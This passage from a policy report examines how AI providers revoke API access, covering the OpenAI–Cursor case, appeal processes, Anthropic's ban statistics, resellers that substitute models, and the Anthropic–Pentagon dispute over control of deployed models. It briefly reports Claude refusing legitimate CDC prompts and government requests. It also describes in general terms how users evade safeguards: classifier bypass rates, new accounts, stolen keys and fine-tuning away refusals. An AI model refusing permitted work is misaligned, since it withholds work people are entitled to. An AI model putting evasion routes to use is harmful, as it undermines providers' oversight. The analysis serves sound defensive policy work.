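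OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act. Codex competes with Cursor, and the market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". Both alternatives described above would have kept programmers paying OpenAI, and the Codex extension would also have introduced them to OpenAI's own product.

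Equal treatment is the hardest test to apply in this case. OpenAI said in 2025 that Anthropic could still use its API, so it doesn't cut off every competitor. That fits its claim that the problem was the record of Musk's companies, but it fits personal hostility equally well. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* described the announcement as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Sam Altman. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion, and a jury had rejected the case in May. It would help to know how OpenAI treated a large customer whose owner admitted a similar breach but never sued it, though no such case is public.

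The reversal is more informative because it makes it unlikely that OpenAI simply wanted to keep its models away from Musk. On 2 December, SpaceX still owned both Cursor and xAI, Musk's record was the same, and Codex was still a competitor. The contract had changed and, according to OpenAI, so had the technology. OpenAI may have used the threat of revocation to get protections against copying, which would be a good result for enforcement, or to get a better price. The companies published neither, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

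The Windsurf case is easier to judge because Anthropic cited no rule or breach, gave very little notice, and restored access to Claude once OpenAI was no longer expected to buy the company. Anthropic also didn't treat all competing tools the same way. Cursor had long competed with Claude Code, yet Anthropic increased Cursor's supply when OpenAI threatened to leave. A provider is free to choose its customers, but it shouldn't count such decisions when it reports how well it enforces its safety rules.

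### Competition law

No competition authority appears to have acted on the Cursor decision before OpenAI reversed it. Europe's rules on switching between cloud services offered little help because, as Constantin pointed out in August, they protect customers who leave a provider, not those it cuts off.

General competition law might apply if the provider were dominant. In Commercial Solvents (1974), the European Court of Justice ruled against a dominant chemical supplier that had stopped selling an ingredient to an existing customer because it wanted to make the finished drug itself. A provider that cut off a coding tool to promote its own would be doing something similar. But in Bronner (1998), the court required the refused service to be indispensable. Cursor could offer models from several companies, and Anthropic's immediate promise of extra capacity would have weakened any claim that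 Cursor couldn't survive without OpenAI's.

American courts are more reluctant to make companies supply their rivals. The Supreme Court ruled against a ski company in 1985 for ending a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor, but in 2004 it described that case as near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

In the closest precedent, the Federal Trade Commission complained that Facebook had cut off competing apps, including the video service Vine, from its API to protect its monopoly. In 2021 a federal judge held that a general policy of refusing API access to competitors was lawful. Cutting off an app that already had access could be unlawful, but Facebook had done so in 2013, too long ago for the injunction the agency wanted. An integrator that loses access to a competitor's model would therefore have to complain quickly.

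A company that builds on another company's model can better protect itself by making sure the original contract includes a long notice period that applies after a change of ownership. Cursor's custom agreement gave it about eleven weeks, while a small developer on Anthropic's standard terms may get only thirty days.

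## Appeals, mistaken bans and the public enforcement record

SpaceX had 76 days and direct talks with OpenAI to try to save Cursor's access, whereas a small developer that OpenAI bans may get only a short e-mail and a link to a form.

### What a banned customer learns

A developer posted an e-mail from OpenAI in a forum thread, *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it had found "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies" and was ending access immediately, but it didn't name a rule. The developer had been trying to verify their identity when the page crashed, and assumed the ban was a system error. A customer who misses the e-mail finds out about the ban when they can't sign in. According to OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account*, the error message is the same whether the customer deleted the account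 or OpenAI closed it.

OpenAI publishes a general list of grounds for closing an account, including breaking the usage policies or terms, ignoring warnings, failing to complete an identity or age check, and signs that someone else has accessed the account. Each calls for a different response from the customer, such as replacing a stolen key or changing a product that broke a rule.

Customers who don't know why they were banned have to guess. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a developer of consumer apps in Britain thought that end users in restricted countries had caused the ban. The developer accepted responsibility and offered to block those countries, without knowing whether that was the reason.

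In its *Policy violations FAQ*, Google promises cloud customers an e-mail that explains why it flagged their project and how to fix the problem. The message in the customer's console can be much vaguer. In *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, one developer quotes a notice of a "Critical problem with your Gemini usage".

Anthropic's listed reasons for banning accounts include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms and opening an account from an unsupported location. Its help page doesn't promise to tell banned users which reason applied. This mattered in October 2026 to Claude users who had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents, as Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID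 Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), and Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the cause. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, but a passport shows citizenship, not where its holder opened an account. These users could have sent proof of address if the problem was location, but they would have had nothing to correct if it was nationality.

### How appeals work

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
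|---|---|---|---|
| Where to appeal | Link in the e-mail, or a web form | Form shown after logging in to the banned account | Appeals page in the project's console |
| What to send | User and organisation IDs, context, steps taken | Answers to the form | Cause, steps taken, whether it was intentional, billing ID, whether the project was compromised |
| Who decides | A person, according to its 2024 report on consumer services | The Safeguards team | A "team member" |
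| Promised reply | "As promptly as possible" | "As soon as we can" | Two business days |

Businesses mostly use the same channels as individuals, but they face extra complications. On Google's cloud, only someone signed in as a project owner can open the appeals page, and Google sends its notices to the address that created the project. If that address belongs to an employee who has left, the warning may go unseen. Google recommends giving each project more than one owner. A second owner also protects the business if Google disables the first owner's personal account, because Google suspends a project when its only owner is suspended.

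Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click a button to request a review, while API customers who want to dispute a warning have to send an e-mail. Google promises Gemini API customers an appeal link when it contacts them about a suspension or closure, but not when it limits their usage.

Google's two-day promise is unreliable. In May 2026, a community manager on Google's forum acknowledged that customers sometimes wait up to three weeks (ErikaB, 2026, *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*). She warned them not to appeal twice, because a duplicate can send them to the back of the queue. Ordinary support staff can't see an appeal's status. In *Requesting Help*, a customer who had waited 11 days complained that the form allowed only 500 characters, barely enough to answer Google's five questions.

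Waiting for a decision on an appeal can do more damage than the original mistake. *Production Outage (5,000+ Users Impacted)* (sanjay_kinta, 2026) describes a financial app that went down after Google flagged a Gemini API key. The developer had deleted the unrestricted keys and was waiting for Google to decide. Such a company could lose most of its users after three weeks without service, even if it wins its appeal.

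OpenAI sometimes decides appeals quickly, but developers complain that nobody seems to have read them. In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, the owner of a small video-script bot reports a rejection within seconds. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan got a final refusal in less than 24 hours, and OpenAI never named the violation. A person could decide a simple case in a day, but not in a few seconds. OpenAI wrote in its European transparency report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations. That report doesn't cover the API, so OpenAI may handle developers' appeals differently.

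These forum posts give only the customer's side, and customers who quickly got their access back had less reason to post. They are good evidence of what the notices and forms look like, but not of how often providers make mistakes.

Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection systems and also hears appeals. Its staff know how those systems go wrong, but they are also judging their own work. None of the three companies offers outside review in its appeal instructions.

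Checking logs can't resolve some disputes, because both sides may be right about the facts but disagree about what the rule means. In one such case, in February 2026, Google acted against heavy users of its coding tool Antigravity, some of whom paid up to $250 a month. The users said they had stayed within their quotas and had received no clear warning, according to Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini*. Google replied that they were running the service through other companies' autonomous agents, which it considered abuse.

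### Anthropic's figures

For each six-month period, Anthropic publishes the number of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
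| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. At the earlier rate, Anthropic would have overturned about 13,000 bans in the first half of 2026 instead of 42,000.

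Anthropic gives no reason for the rise in bans, and nobody else seems to have explained it publicly. Until mid-2025 Anthropic described these figures as enforcement of its usage policy, and it has since broadened the stated grounds to include its consumer terms, commercial terms and regional restrictions. But it was already using the broader wording for the late 2025 figures, before the big jump, so the change can't fully explain the rise.

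Child safety can't explain the jump either. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. Even if each had led to a separate ban, they would account for about 0.1% of total bans.

Resellers that open accounts by the thousand are a more plausible cause, since Anthropic has described networks with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. But the operator of such a network would probably abandon most banned accounts without appealing, so if these accounts made up most of the increase, the share of bans appealed should have dropped sharply. It barely changed, which weakly suggests that Anthropic was also banning many more real users. It may have had far more users, or its detectors may have become stricter.

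Appeals may have succeeded more often because Anthropic's bans became less accurate, its reviewers became more lenient, or one faulty detector produced a large batch of bans that Anthropic later reversed. Monthly figures would help to tell these explanations apart, because a single bad batch would show up as a spike in reversals.

### How many bans were mistakes

Even a fairly accurate detector can flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones. The number of successful appeals includes only the resulting mistakes that customers challenged and Anthropic acknowledged.

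The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026. That would be the true error rate only if every wrongly banned customer appealed and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. If instead the share of wrongful bans among customers who didn't appeal matched the share of appeals that succeeded, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than spammers do. But some innocent people give up, miss the e-mail or switch to another company's model.

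Anthropic could narrow this range by having experienced reviewers check a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they found 30 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the true error rate would probably be between 2% and 4%, or roughly 230,000 to 460,000 wrongly banned accounts.

The totals also combine everyone from a student with a free account to a company with a million end users. Suppose that 10,000 of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to integrators, that half of them appealed and that half of those won. Anthropic would have wrongly cut off at least 2,500 businesses, a quarter of the integrators it banned. But those businesses would make up only 6% of the overturned bans, so the published totals would look almost the same if it had made no mistakes about integrators.

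The figures also omit which rule each account broke, whether Anthropic warned the customer first, and how long the violation lasted before Anthropic noticed. Bans could rise because Anthropic is catching a larger share of offenders, because there are more offenders, or because the same people keep coming back under new names.

### What other providers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Five of these concerned usage policies: who may use the model, which uses the company permits, how it enforces the policy, how often it does so, and how the policy differs between regions. Anthropic got all five points, Google four and OpenAI three. Microsoft declined to take part.

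Every company got the points for listing permitted users and uses, so the two OpenAI missed were among the remaining three. OpenAI had become less open about enforcement. For the 2024 index, it could cite a description of how its reviewers, classifiers, warnings and suspensions worked together. The corresponding document for its o3 model covered little more than the model's ability to refuse some image requests.

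Anthropic's record may be incomplete despite its full marks. The index awards a point for disclosing enforcement statistics, and a company can earn it with a single total for all kinds of customer. The 2025 edition dropped earlier questions about whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals, so a company could score well on enforcement while telling banned customers nothing.

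Google's and Microsoft's descriptions of their abuse monitoring do not include the number of API customers they have suspended, and threat reports cover only selected cases.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires many companies to publish regular reports on content moderation. Anthropic's report for May to December 2025 covers only certain features of Claude.ai in the EU. Anthropic notes that the EU's reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

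OpenAI's report for 2024 covers ChatGPT, its search feature, customised GPTs and the store that lists them, and two discussion forums, but not the API. OpenAI therefore has to account for removing a developer from the forum where developers discuss the API, but not from the API itself.

OpenAI says little about mistakes in its written report, even for the services the report covers. In a section on accuracy and the possible rate of error, OpenAI explains that it trains and checks its reviewers and that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test, but it doesn't give an error rate for account terminations.

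### Rights to reasons and a review

An integrator's rights depend mainly on its contract, especially in the United States, where no general law requires a private supplier to explain why it has dropped a business customer. The standard contracts include no right to a detailed explanation or an independent review. Anthropic also excludes liability for lost profits, so an integrator that proves its ban was a mistake may still recover nothing.

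The Digital Services Act gives stronger rights to users of the services it covers, including businesses. A company that hosts users' content and suspends an account over that content must explain which facts and rule it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Larger online platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not decide them by software alone. A user who loses can go to a certified dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

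These rights probably don't apply to a model API. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information and distributes it to the public at a user's request. OpenAI's API returns an answer to the homework company's server, and the company decides what to show its students. A customised GPT in OpenAI's public store fits the definition much better.

A 2019 EU regulation gave businesses that sell through marketplaces and app stores a right to be told the reasons for termination and, in most cases, to get 30 days' notice. It covers services that connect businesses with consumers, so it was never much help against a model provider. The homework company could have invoked it against an app store that removed its app, but hardly against the supplier of its model. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

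Data protection law may help developers who work under their own names. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can challenge decisions that software makes alone if the consequences are serious enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this rule to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, because Uber could not show that its staff had played more than a symbolic part in the decisions. A freelance developer whose income depends on an API could make a similar argument, but a company could not, because the regulation protects only people.

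For most integrators, the best time to secure these rights is before signing. A customer large enough to negotiate can ask for a named contact, a deadline for deciding appeals, and a requirement that the provider identify the rule it says was broken and at least one offending request. Smaller customers have to accept the provider's standard terms.

### A safe harbor for researchers

Researchers who test a model's safeguards have to send it the kinds of requests that providers look for when they ban people. OpenAI forbids unsolicited testing, so even a ban that correctly applies its rules could remove someone who was trying to help. A group that builds a simulated toy, as PIRG did, uses its own account and could lose it, while people who test a talking toy they bought are using the toymaker's account.

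In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Midjourney had already banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

A promise never to suspend anyone who claims to be doing research would be useless, because criminals would make the same claim and a provider can't tell them from researchers by their prompts. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that independent organisations such as universities could vet researchers, and that companies should offer a transparent appeals process to those they suspend. Vetting researchers before they start testing protects a short project better, since an appeal won after three weeks may come too late. But vetting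 favours people affiliated with a university over artists or small consumer groups.

Protection from lawsuits is easier to promise, because it requires little of the company and leaves it free to ban researchers. The transparency index covers only this protection. A company can earn the point by publishing its policy on legal action against researchers, even if it suspends all of them.

### Figures a useful record would contain

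Someone judging how well a provider polices integrators would need these figures for each reporting period:

- The number of active API customers and the number the provider warned, restricted, suspended and terminated, with integrators, intermediaries and individual subscribers counted separately.
- The rule behind each sanction. Spam, child safety, copying a model, and a failed identity check should not share a total.
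- How the provider learned of the violation, whether from a classifier, a reviewer, another company or a member of the public.
- The typical time from the first known violation to detection, and from detection to action. The slowest tenth of cases matters as much as the median, since a long-running violation can do most of the harm.
- The share of warned customers that fixed the problem before the deadline.
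- Appeals by type of customer, with the typical wait, the share that a person decided and the share that succeeded.
- An error rate from a random sample of bans, including bans that nobody appealed.
- An estimate of how many banned accounts belonged to people or companies the provider had banned before.

Providers already need much of this information to run their systems. A reviewer can't decide an appeal without knowing which rule the customer allegedly broke, and the provider's records should show when the customer appealed and when it got an answer. The sample of bans and the estimate of returning offenders would take extra work.

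Publishing averages for thousands of customers would tell an offender little about how to escape detection. Figures for very small categories are more sensitive. If a provider had suspended only two intermediaries in six months, other companies might guess which ones, so the provider could combine several periods before publishing that figure.

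## How much harm revocation prevents

A ban prevents only the harm that a product would have gone on to do, minus any harm the company still does without the account. The number of bans therefore doesn't measure how much harm they prevented, even when the error rate is known.

### Harm before the cut-off

A hypothetical product gives 1,000 harmful answers a day. The provider detects the problem after 150 days, warns the integrator, and cuts off access seven days later. By then the product has given 157,000 harmful answers.

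| What the provider changes | Harmful answers before the cut-off | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 157,000 | |
| Drops the seven-day warning | 150,000 | About 4% |
| Halves the time to detection | 82,000 | About 48% |
| Both | 75,000 | About 52% |

Dropping the warning would prevent 7,000 harmful answers, but honest companies would lose the chance to fix a mistake. Halving the time to detection would prevent 75,000, and it wouldn't hurt honest customers unless the provider did it by accepting more false flags.

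The seven-day warning adds so little harm here only because detection takes so long. If the provider took a week to notice the product, the warning period would account for half of the harm. For detection, 150 days is a reasonable guess, since the AkiraBot spammers kept their access for at least about five months.

Few products start at full size. If the harmful answers doubled every 30 days, the final week would account for about 15% of the total, and halving the time to detection would prevent about 85%. Early detection prevents a larger share of the harm when a product is growing, but it is also harder, because a small product produces less for classifiers to flag and the public to notice.

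### Acts that can't be undone

This arithmetic holds only if harm builds up day by day, so that stopping sooner always prevents some of it. That is roughly true of spam, but not when someone wants instructions for a weapon and needs only one good answer. If they get that answer on the third day, a ban on the fourth does no more to keep it from them than a ban on day 157.

A ban can still help if it comes before the person gets a dangerous answer, because it limits how many times they can try. In Anthropic's 2025 test of its weapons classifiers, 4.4% of artificial attempts got through. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Banning that person after five attempts would reduce the chance to about 20%. But someone who could open 20 accounts and make five attempts on each would again have a 99% chance.

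Real attempts aren't independent, because a person who finds wording that works can use it again. Getting past a classifier once also doesn't produce a weapon. The calculation still shows why a provider has to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and why a banned person's return matters most for the most serious harms.

Long projects give the provider more time to revoke access. If the provider cuts off someone who needs a model's help for months of laboratory work, that person loses the remaining help but keeps what they have already learned.

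### Ways to carry on after a ban

A banned integrator has several ways to keep its product running, and the provider can see only some of them.

| Route | What the original provider sees | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A new account | The traffic, under a new name | The provider, if it links the accounts |
| A reseller | The traffic, under the reseller's name | The reseller, or the provider by banning the reseller |
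| A stolen key | The traffic, under the victim's name | The victim or the provider, by disabling the key |
| Another provider's model | Nothing | The other provider |
| An open-weight model | Nothing | Whoever controls the computers it runs on |

How much harm a ban prevents depends on how long the integrator takes to return and how much of its business survives. Suppose the invented product would have run for another year and given 365,000 more harmful answers. If the integrator returns at full volume after three days, the ban prevents 3,000 of them, or less than 1%. If the integrator needs 90 days to rebuild the product on a weaker model and loses half its users, the ban prevents 227,500, or 62%.

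Some offenders open a new account each time they are banned. If the provider takes ten days to recognise each new account and the offender takes five days to open the next one, the offender's product runs two-thirds of the time. If the provider takes only one day, the product runs one-sixth of the time. A provider that has already banned someone knows that person's prompts, payment details and habits, so it should be able to use what it learned to detect the next account much faster.

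### How often banned customers return

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft don't publish the share of banned integrators that come back, so the evidence consists of individual cases and indirect measurements.

The cases show that determined offenders return quickly. The operator of the virus researchers' platform regained access to Claude within days, and the networks that copied Claude routinely replaced banned accounts. But threat reports leave out developers who get banned for a careless product and give up, so the share of banned developers who return is probably lower than the reports suggest.

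It is also easier to give an example of key theft than to measure how common it is. In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately left a working Amazon cloud key where thieves would find it. Within minutes somebody was using it for a sexual roleplay service, which sent more than 75,000 requests to AI models over two days. Like other integrators, the service had a product and customers, but it was using someone else's account. Such a service needs a steady supply of stolen keys, because the owner of a key may notice the bill at any time and cancel the key.

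The evidence on resellers is better. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models through their own keys, don't document where they get it, and serve regions that the original provider refuses to serve. The researchers started with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code called a language model's API. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one shadow API. The researchers then followed the addresses to other projects and identified 17 such services in 187 papers.

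Most of the researchers behind these papers worked in places such as China, where access to some of these models is restricted. They were academics rather than banned businesses, and price also attracted some of them, so the 23% doesn't measure how many businesses regain access after a ban. It does show that when a provider refuses to serve a large group of people, many of them can still get what looks like its model, and feel safe enough to publish the code.

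Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Eleven used the same family of free software for managing and reselling access, so a banned reseller is probably easy to replace. Four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. An integrator that moves to such a service may therefore lose access again even if the original provider does nothing.

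It may also get a worse model. In this audit, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a test of medical questions through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers that Zhang and colleagues examined closely. Huxiu's figures on the poor performance of resold models came from the same audit.

### Which model a reseller delivers

A second audit shows how this problem complicates tracing. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test based on obscure facts. At the edge of what a model knows, it often repeats the same answer to a question, even a wrong one, while other models tend to give different answers. The researchers collected a few hundred such questions for each model through a trusted channel and measured how often the genuine model contradicted its own earlier answers. They then put the questions to resellers and flagged any reseller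 that contradicted those earlier answers significantly more often than the genuine model had.

In controlled trials with 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that a reseller would have had a plausible financial motive to make, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. The researchers then tested 28 endpoints, each one model sold by one reseller, across six reselling platforms. Seven didn't match the advertised model.

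Six of those seven were sold as Claude models and the other as GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. All six endpoints sold as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed. The worst case was an endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6, whose answers differed from the recorded ones 48% of the time, compared with 4% for the real model. Two of the other Claude results were close to the threshold, so those two flags are much less certain than the other five.

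On seven platforms that sold Claude at two prices, the researchers flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five and the more expensive version on one. This is consistent with resellers substituting a cheaper model to save money. But Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to look further, because the test doesn't show why the answers differ. The platforms also weren't a random sample, so the 25% can't be generalized to all resellers.

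An investigator who traces a product using a false model name will start at the wrong company. For example, a toymaker may believe it is buying Claude from a reseller that actually supplies a different model. If a tester speaks an odd sentence to the toy and asks Anthropic to search for it, Anthropic will find nothing, because the request went to the other model. Banning the reseller from Claude wouldn't stop the toy from talking either.

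Some resellers may send only part of their traffic to a substitute, which makes an empty search even harder to interpret. If a reseller diverted half of its requests at random, a single planted sentence would have a 50% chance of not reaching the original provider. With five sentences sent in separate requests, the chance that none would reach the provider falls to about 3%. An investigator who expects a reseller to be involved should therefore plant several.

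The 21 endpoints that passed are not much easier to trace, because the provider still has to get the integrator's name from the reseller, and an anonymous reseller that never applied for OpenAI's approval has not promised to help.

Once the questions exist, auditing an endpoint sold as GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model the researchers tried, costs about 67 cents. An integrator could afford to check its supplier every week. A provider could use the audit to decide which resellers to pursue, since a reseller that passes is using real access that the provider can find and cut off.

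### Models on other companies' computers

If a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the cloud company holds the account, so the provider may need its help to cut the customer off. According to Ansari, Google's safety addendum for designated "Advanced AI" models, including Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and recent versions of Claude Opus, contains specific procedures for consent and revocation.

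If the model provider and the cloud company don't cooperate, a ban on the provider's own API leaves the customer's cloud account untouched, as in ByteDance's case. For a ban to work everywhere, the provider has to tell each cloud company whom it has banned, and each cloud company has to identify that customer among its own, possibly under a subsidiary's name.

The provider has even less control when a copy of the model runs on a customer's isolated network. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department made unusually detailed evidence about this public.

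The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March, the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon argued, among other things, that Anthropic might "pull the plug" over its views on AI safety, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) put it. Anthropic replied in a court filing that it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

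The evidence supported Anthropic on this point. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) describes how the military's version, Claude Gov, works. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the department or a main contractor, it can't see the prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. A monitoring tool records risk scores, but Anthropic can't read them and the tool can't intervene. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit". By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

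The court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a Pentagon supply chain risk designation made under a different law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

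The appeals court's observation is compatible with Anthropic's lack of a kill switch, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them on a network its maker can't access. But the maker can't add a refusal later or withdraw the model from a customer that breaks its promises.

Anthropic keeps some influence because it can decline to supply future models. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, so the customer has to replace it completely to get a better one. Without a replacement, the old model would gradually fall behind. This sanction is weak against a customer that is content with its current model. Anthropic would also have to learn of the violation from a person before it could act, since it receives no logs.

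The dispute also showed how replaceable a model can be. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that one model could be swapped for another on a classified network in minutes, though retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. One of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. A banned integrator could make the same technical change if it found another willing provider.

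### What revocation does well

Revocation works best against people who weren't trying very hard to break the rules. A small company that put an adult chatbot into a toy without reading the policy has no spare accounts and no wish to buy stolen API keys, and it may need only a warning.

Ansari rated twenty ways to oversee AI models in use. He judged 13 of them adequate against users with few resources, six against moderately capable users, three against the most capable, and none against a state that runs the AI system itself. Revocation is only one of several enforcement methods in the study, so these counts describe safeguards in general.

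For determined offenders, revocation is a business cost. For example, a scammer who pays $20 for each new account and earns $50 a day from it would profit unless the provider banned each account within about ten hours. If stricter identity checks raised the price of an account to $500, a ban within ten days would be enough. A provider can therefore make up for slow detection by making accounts harder to get, or the other way round. Neither approach will deter a spy agency, which doesn't need to make a profit.

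The threat of revocation also affects companies that never lose access. An integrator has a reason to police its own users if one abuser could make all of them lose service. OpenAI's suspension may also have prompted FoloToy's safety audit, though the bad publicity alone might have led to it.

This incentive has limits. A company that is cut off loses only what its access is worth to it, which may be little if another provider will take its business the same day. A company that expects harsh treatment may also hide what its users are doing. Warnings and blocks on individual users help because they give an honest company a reason to send the provider more information.

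The last advantage of revocation is that investigators only have to review a small number of suspects. In the earlier invented population of a million customers, one person spending half an hour on each customer would need about 270 years to review everyone, but only about three years to review those who were flagged. The harmless majority can start work at once, and most of them never hear from an investigator.

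### Prior approval, refusals and legal liability

A provider can also approve products before launch or train its models to refuse harmful requests, and the law can make companies pay for the damage they cause. Each of these measures suits some harms better than others.

| Harm | Safeguard that fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, scams and other harm that builds up over many requests | Revocation | Offenders return |
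| A product that is wrong for its audience, such as an adult chatbot in a toy | Prior approval | The maker can lie or change the product later |
| A single answer that could help cause a disaster | Refusals, with prior approval for experts who need exceptions | One failure may be enough |
| Misuse on a network the provider can't reach | Refusals | The provider can't correct them remotely |
| Serious injury or loss caused by an identifiable company | Legal liability | Payment comes years later, if at all |

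Prior approval is the only one of these measures that can stop a bad product before anybody uses it. If reviewers rejected half of all products like the one that gave 157,000 harmful answers, they would prevent an average of 78,500 harmful answers per product, slightly more than the provider would prevent by halving its time to detection. A provider could achieve this without reviewing every product, for example by requiring approval only for products aimed at children.

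Approval works poorly for urgent or unpredictable uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Defense Department, said the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its two restrictions. He took this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. Whether or not his account was fair, a customer in an emergency can't wait for a supplier to review a request, so the supplier has to decide in advance what the customer may do.

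Refusals work within seconds and apply to every customer, including those who return under new names, so they are the natural first defence against irreversible harm. Revocation limits how often someone can try to get around them. But refusals are based only on the text a model receives, and they can mistakenly block legitimate users. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then had to arrange suitable access, according to the order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

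Refusals are also easier to remove from an open-weight model. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and Ansari cites experiments in which such training disabled safeguards. The provider of a hosted model can limit what customers train it to do, and can revoke their access if they try to remove its refusals.

Legal liability prevents harm mainly by making companies fear having to pay for it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that this fear is too weak when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it will probably escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to an anonymous reseller or a two-person start-up. An established toymaker with insurance and plenty of stock is a much better target for a lawsuit.

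Whether a victim has a claim worth bringing also depends on the type of harm. AkiraBot posted spam on more than 80,000 websites, but hardly any of their owners lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. A child who suffers a serious injury does have a claim worth bringing. The EU's 2024 product liability directive makes such claims easier for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Many children who hear something upsetting from a toy would still not suffer harm that meets that standard.

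A lawsuit is far too slow to stop a product that gives 1,000 harmful answers a day. But unlike a ban, it can compensate people the product harmed in the 157 days before the provider revoked its access.
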